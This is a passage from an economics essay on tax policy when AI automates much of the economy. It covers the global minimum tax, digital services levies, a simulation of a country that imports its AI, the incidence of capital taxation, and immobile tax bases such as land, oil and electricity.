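| Forecast from July 2026, with the US exemption | $91–155 billion | 3.2–5.4% |

The first-year estimate comes from *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper that compares groups just above and just below the €750 million revenue threshold, before and after the tax began. Effective tax rates rose by 1 to 2 percentage points more in the groups above the threshold, and the paper found no significant fall in their investment or employment. The method is sensible, but results for a group with revenue of €800 million may not apply to Apple or Microsoft. The first year also predates the American exemption and many countries' domestic top-up taxes.

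Even the highest first-year figure is about 0.1 per cent of world GDP. OECD members raise 8.8 per cent of their GDP from payroll contributions, so the minimum tax can't replace taxes on wages, though it can protect existing taxes on profit.

There is no comparable measurement of profit shifting yet. The OECD (2026) uses a model to forecast that the minimum tax will reduce it by between 22.6 and 44.6 per cent. Even if the forecast is right, more than half would remain. The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns for a more ambitious reform under discussion at the United Nations, puts the potential gain from that reform at $394 billion in *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026). That is three to four times the minimum tax's first-year revenue.

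Some of the clearest winners so far are places multinationals have used to avoid tax. Ireland expects €5 billion from the minimum tax next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. Guernsey's treasury lead told the Financial Times that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax (quoted in Speck, *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, 2026).

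*A Global Minimum Tax for Large Firms Only* (2024) predicted from its model that havens would lose revenue and other countries would gain. That has not happened so far, and for now the havens collect the tax first. It could still happen if groups gradually move profit back to where they make it. The paper also predicted that havens would keep lower rates for companies below the threshold, as Ireland has done with its 12.5 per cent rate.

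Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, expects investment to fall later, partly because the allowance for payroll and assets is shrinking. The effect of this shrinkage looks small. For a group with payroll of 100, assets of 100 and a top-up rate of 10 per cent, the allowance falls from 16.8 in 2026 to 10 in 2033, which adds less than 0.7 to its annual tax. Michel also estimates that higher effective rates will eventually cut investment by about 8 per cent. This estimate assumes that investment falls by almost 5 per cent for each percentage point added to the effective rate, which is a strong response. The OECD's single year of data is too short to rule out such a response.

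### Taxing revenue where the customers are

Some governments charge a digital services tax on a technology company's revenue from local users, which avoids having to work out where the company earns its profit. Britain has charged 2 per cent since 2020 on revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces. In the royalty example, a 2 per cent tax on revenue from AI services would raise 2 from sales of 100, however large the royalty was. To replace the 7 that the levy lost, the rate would have to be 7 per cent. The British tax was not designed for AI models, so a company that sells access to one could fall outside it.

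Revenue, however, is a poor measure of a company's ability to pay. A 2 per cent tax on sales takes 4 per cent of the profit of a company that keeps half of its revenue as profit, but 20 per cent of the profit of one that keeps a tenth. Companies can also pass the tax on to their customers. After Britain introduced its tax, Google added a 2 per cent charge for British advertisers and Amazon raised its fees for British sellers.

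The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against its companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives an account of the dispute up to June 2026:

- Between 2019 and 2021, the United States investigated digital taxes in France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and Britain. It decided on tariffs of 25 per cent, then suspended them during talks at the OECD.
- In early 2025, Trump ordered officials to renew the investigations.
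- Canada repealed its digital tax, India dropped a similar levy and Italy agreed to reform its own.
- France considered a higher rate, and the United States warned that it would retaliate in proportion.

In late October 2026 governments asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*. Bruegel doubts that the United States will ever accept an agreement that lets other countries tax part of the profits of the most successful US companies.

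Threatened US tariffs could easily cost a small exporting country more than a digital tax would raise. Suppose the tax would raise $2 for every $40 the country exports to the United States. If a 25 per cent tariff reduced what exporters earn on those sales by only a tenth, they would lose $4.

### A simulation of a country that imports its AI

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* examines what a digital tax could raise if AI did much more of the work. In its main scenario, a foreign company owns the AI and charges a country like Britain well above cost for it. The excess, a rent of about 13 per cent of the country's output, goes abroad every year as a licence fee that local firms can deduct, much like the royalty of 70.

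| Tax | Revenue, share of output | Foreign owners' share of the country's capital in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% digital levy on AI | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 3.9–4.0% | 40% |

An ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing, because the licence fee removes the rent from the tax base and competition eliminates the remaining profit. When the simulation also cuts the share of AI servers in the country from 100 to 20 per cent, the corporate tax base stays empty, but the levy still raises about 3.7 per cent of output and the withholding tax about 3.9 per cent.

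The steady revenue is built into the model, which defines both taxes by where customers use the AI and where the fee comes from, so server location can't affect either. The paper acknowledges this and then tests a more realistic form of avoidance, in which the owner books part of the fee through a low-tax country. With both taxes in force, this reduces revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 per cent of output. The paper therefore recommends pairing a digital levy with rules on where companies can report their income.

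The levy also becomes expensive if the owner supplies less AI when taxes rise. In the case mentioned earlier, output settles at about 78 per cent of its untaxed level. If the two taxes still took 7.6 per cent of this smaller output, a country that would otherwise produce 100 units would lose 22 to collect about 6 in tax. Some of the lost output would have gone abroad as rent, but residents would still be considerably poorer. The paper describes the size of this loss as illustrative, and the yearly damage had to be capped to keep the long-run result believable.

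These are simulations, and several assumptions drive them:

- **The rent.** The model sets it at a quarter of the value added in work that AI can do. Leading AI companies were still making losses when the paper appeared. If free models forced prices down to cost, there would be no rent to tax.
- **The rates.** Britain's actual tax is 2 per cent, although on a different base, and treaties rarely allow withholding at 30 per cent.
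- **Foreign ownership.** The owner can spend its rent only on assets in the country, which is why it ends up with 69 per cent of the capital. If it took all the rent home as goods, it would end up with none, though output would also be lower.
- **Retaliation.** The model has no tariffs.

The ranking of the taxes is more reliable than the amounts. It holds for every size of rent tested in the paper, because a tax on robots doesn't apply to a licence fee for software.

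### Why workers can end up paying a tax on capital

Taxing capital is also a problem for a small country even if nobody shifts profits on paper. Investors will invest there only if they earn as much after tax as they could elsewhere.

Suppose the world return is 5 per cent and one small country taxes income from capital at 20 per cent. Capital there must earn 6.25 per cent before tax. Investors let some machines wear out and put their money elsewhere, until the remaining machines are scarce enough to earn that return. Workers with fewer machines produce less, so their wages fall. The table uses the same production function as the wage-tax formula in the section on the extreme case, with a capital share of 0.4.

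| | No tax | One small country taxes capital | Every country taxes capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital stock (index) | 100 | 69 | 100 |
| Output | 100 | 86.2 | 100 |
| Wages | 60 | 51.7 | 60 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Owners' return after tax | 5% | 5% | 4% |

When only one country charges the tax, its workers lose 8.3, the government collects 6.9, and the owners lose nothing. The workers would be better off paying the 6.9 directly. When every country charges the tax, the owners pay it. The last column assumes that people save as much as before, which makes the tax look somewhat better than it is.

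Real economies fall between the two cases. Clemens Fuest, Andreas Peichl and Sebastian Siegloch studied 6,800 changes in German local business taxes over 20 years and found that workers bore about half the cost. Part of a company's profit is economic rent that depends on its location, and the company will not give that up to avoid a tax.

If automation let machines run without workers and they earned 5 per cent in any country, the same tax would drive all of them abroad. Wages would not fall, because they would no longer depend on the machines, but the government would collect nothing.

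### Trammell and Patel's case for acting together

This is roughly the future that Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, wants governments to prepare for. Today, an owner who saves more has to find workers to use the extra machines. This lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which limits inequality. With full automation that limit disappears, and those who start out rich and save most pull steadily further ahead. Trammell and Patel argue that a highly progressive tax on capital would then be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and that it has to be international because capital would move more easily than it does now. They give three reasons:

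1. Investors move capital mostly by choosing where to put new investment. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and owners reinvest it all in the country with lower taxes, that country takes about a decade to have twice as much capital as its rival. If capital earns 100 per cent, it takes a year at most.
2. Factories now have to be near skilled workers. Robot factories could go almost anywhere.
3. Some capital might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction.

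They also expect coordination to become harder. Tax havens today are usually small economies that other countries can pressure, but a country that attracted most of the world's robots might outgrow all the others and ignore that pressure.

Some critics reply that the premise is wrong, or at least premature. Brian Albrecht objects that taxing capital hurts workers until robots have completely replaced them, an argument that fits the middle column of the table. Imas and Forethought expect people to keep paying for human work, in which case wages would remain a large tax base. Trammell and Patel agree that capital and labour have complemented each other in the past, but disagree with their critics about how long that will last.

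Another option is to tax consumption instead, as Korinek and Lockwood propose. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned in equal grants, would be efficient in an economy run entirely on capital. They object that it would still let ownership become ever more concentrated, which matters to them because ownership brings political power.

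Their argument about mobility also applies mainly to taxes charged where the machines are. A country can instead tax its residents on everything they own, wherever it is. Moving a factory abroad doesn't reduce that tax, and Trammell and Patel themselves say that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is. The Scandinavian evidence on wealth taxes in the previous section supports this. Countries would need to share information about who owns what, but that is easier to agree on than a common tax rate, and more than 100 countries already exchange bank account data automatically. A tax on residents would not help a country whose machines belong to foreigners.

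Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström are more cautious in *AI, Automation and Taxation* (2024). They think AI may justify changing the level of capital taxes and the structure of taxes on pay. But they warn that very progressive taxes and a universal basic income could weaken the incentive to work, slow growth and leave households worse off in the long run. That warning matters most while output depends on people working. Trammell and Patel describe an economy where output no longer depends on human work, though even they accept that taxing capital would slow growth.

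The minimum tax offers some early evidence on whether countries can coordinate. More than 60 countries and territories have applied it, more than a pessimist would have expected. But *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) finds large differences in how 223 tax systems apply it, and the United States, which has the most valuable AI companies, obtained an exemption by threatening other countries. Countries would have much stronger reasons to stay out of an agreement to tax capital heavily.

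### What cannot easily move

A government that can't count on such an agreement can look for things that stay put.

Land is the traditional example, because its owner can't take it abroad and taxing it doesn't reduce how much of it there is. But a tax on land can't raise more than the land earns, and Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income, including land's, at no more than 5 per cent. In the 100-person economy, taking all of that would raise at most 50 of the 300 that the welfare state costs.

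Profits from a very valuable natural resource can be taxed at a high rate. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for ordinary companies. Oil companies keep drilling in Norway because the oil is there and because the state, in effect, bears the same share of their costs.

Customers also stay where they are, so a company can't avoid VAT or digital levies by using a royalty to move its profits abroad. It can still refuse to serve those customers. Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A company is unlikely to leave the whole American or European market over a levy of a few per cent of its revenue, but it might leave a small market.

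Cheap and plentiful electricity gives a country some power to tax. If a data centre costs 20 a year less to run there than at the next-best site, the government can charge up to 20 a year, for instance through a tax on the electricity the data centre uses, without giving the company a reason to build elsewhere. Above that, the company will choose the other site.

Once the company has built the data centre, the government could raise the tax further, because the building and its grid connection can't be moved. But the building lasts 15 to 30 years, while the most advanced chips become obsolete in two or three, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. The owner can install the next set of chips in another country, and other companies will notice how the government treated the first one. In that simulation, even a data centre that stays would provide only a modest tax base, because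 the lasting profit comes from the AI model, which its owner can license from anywhere.
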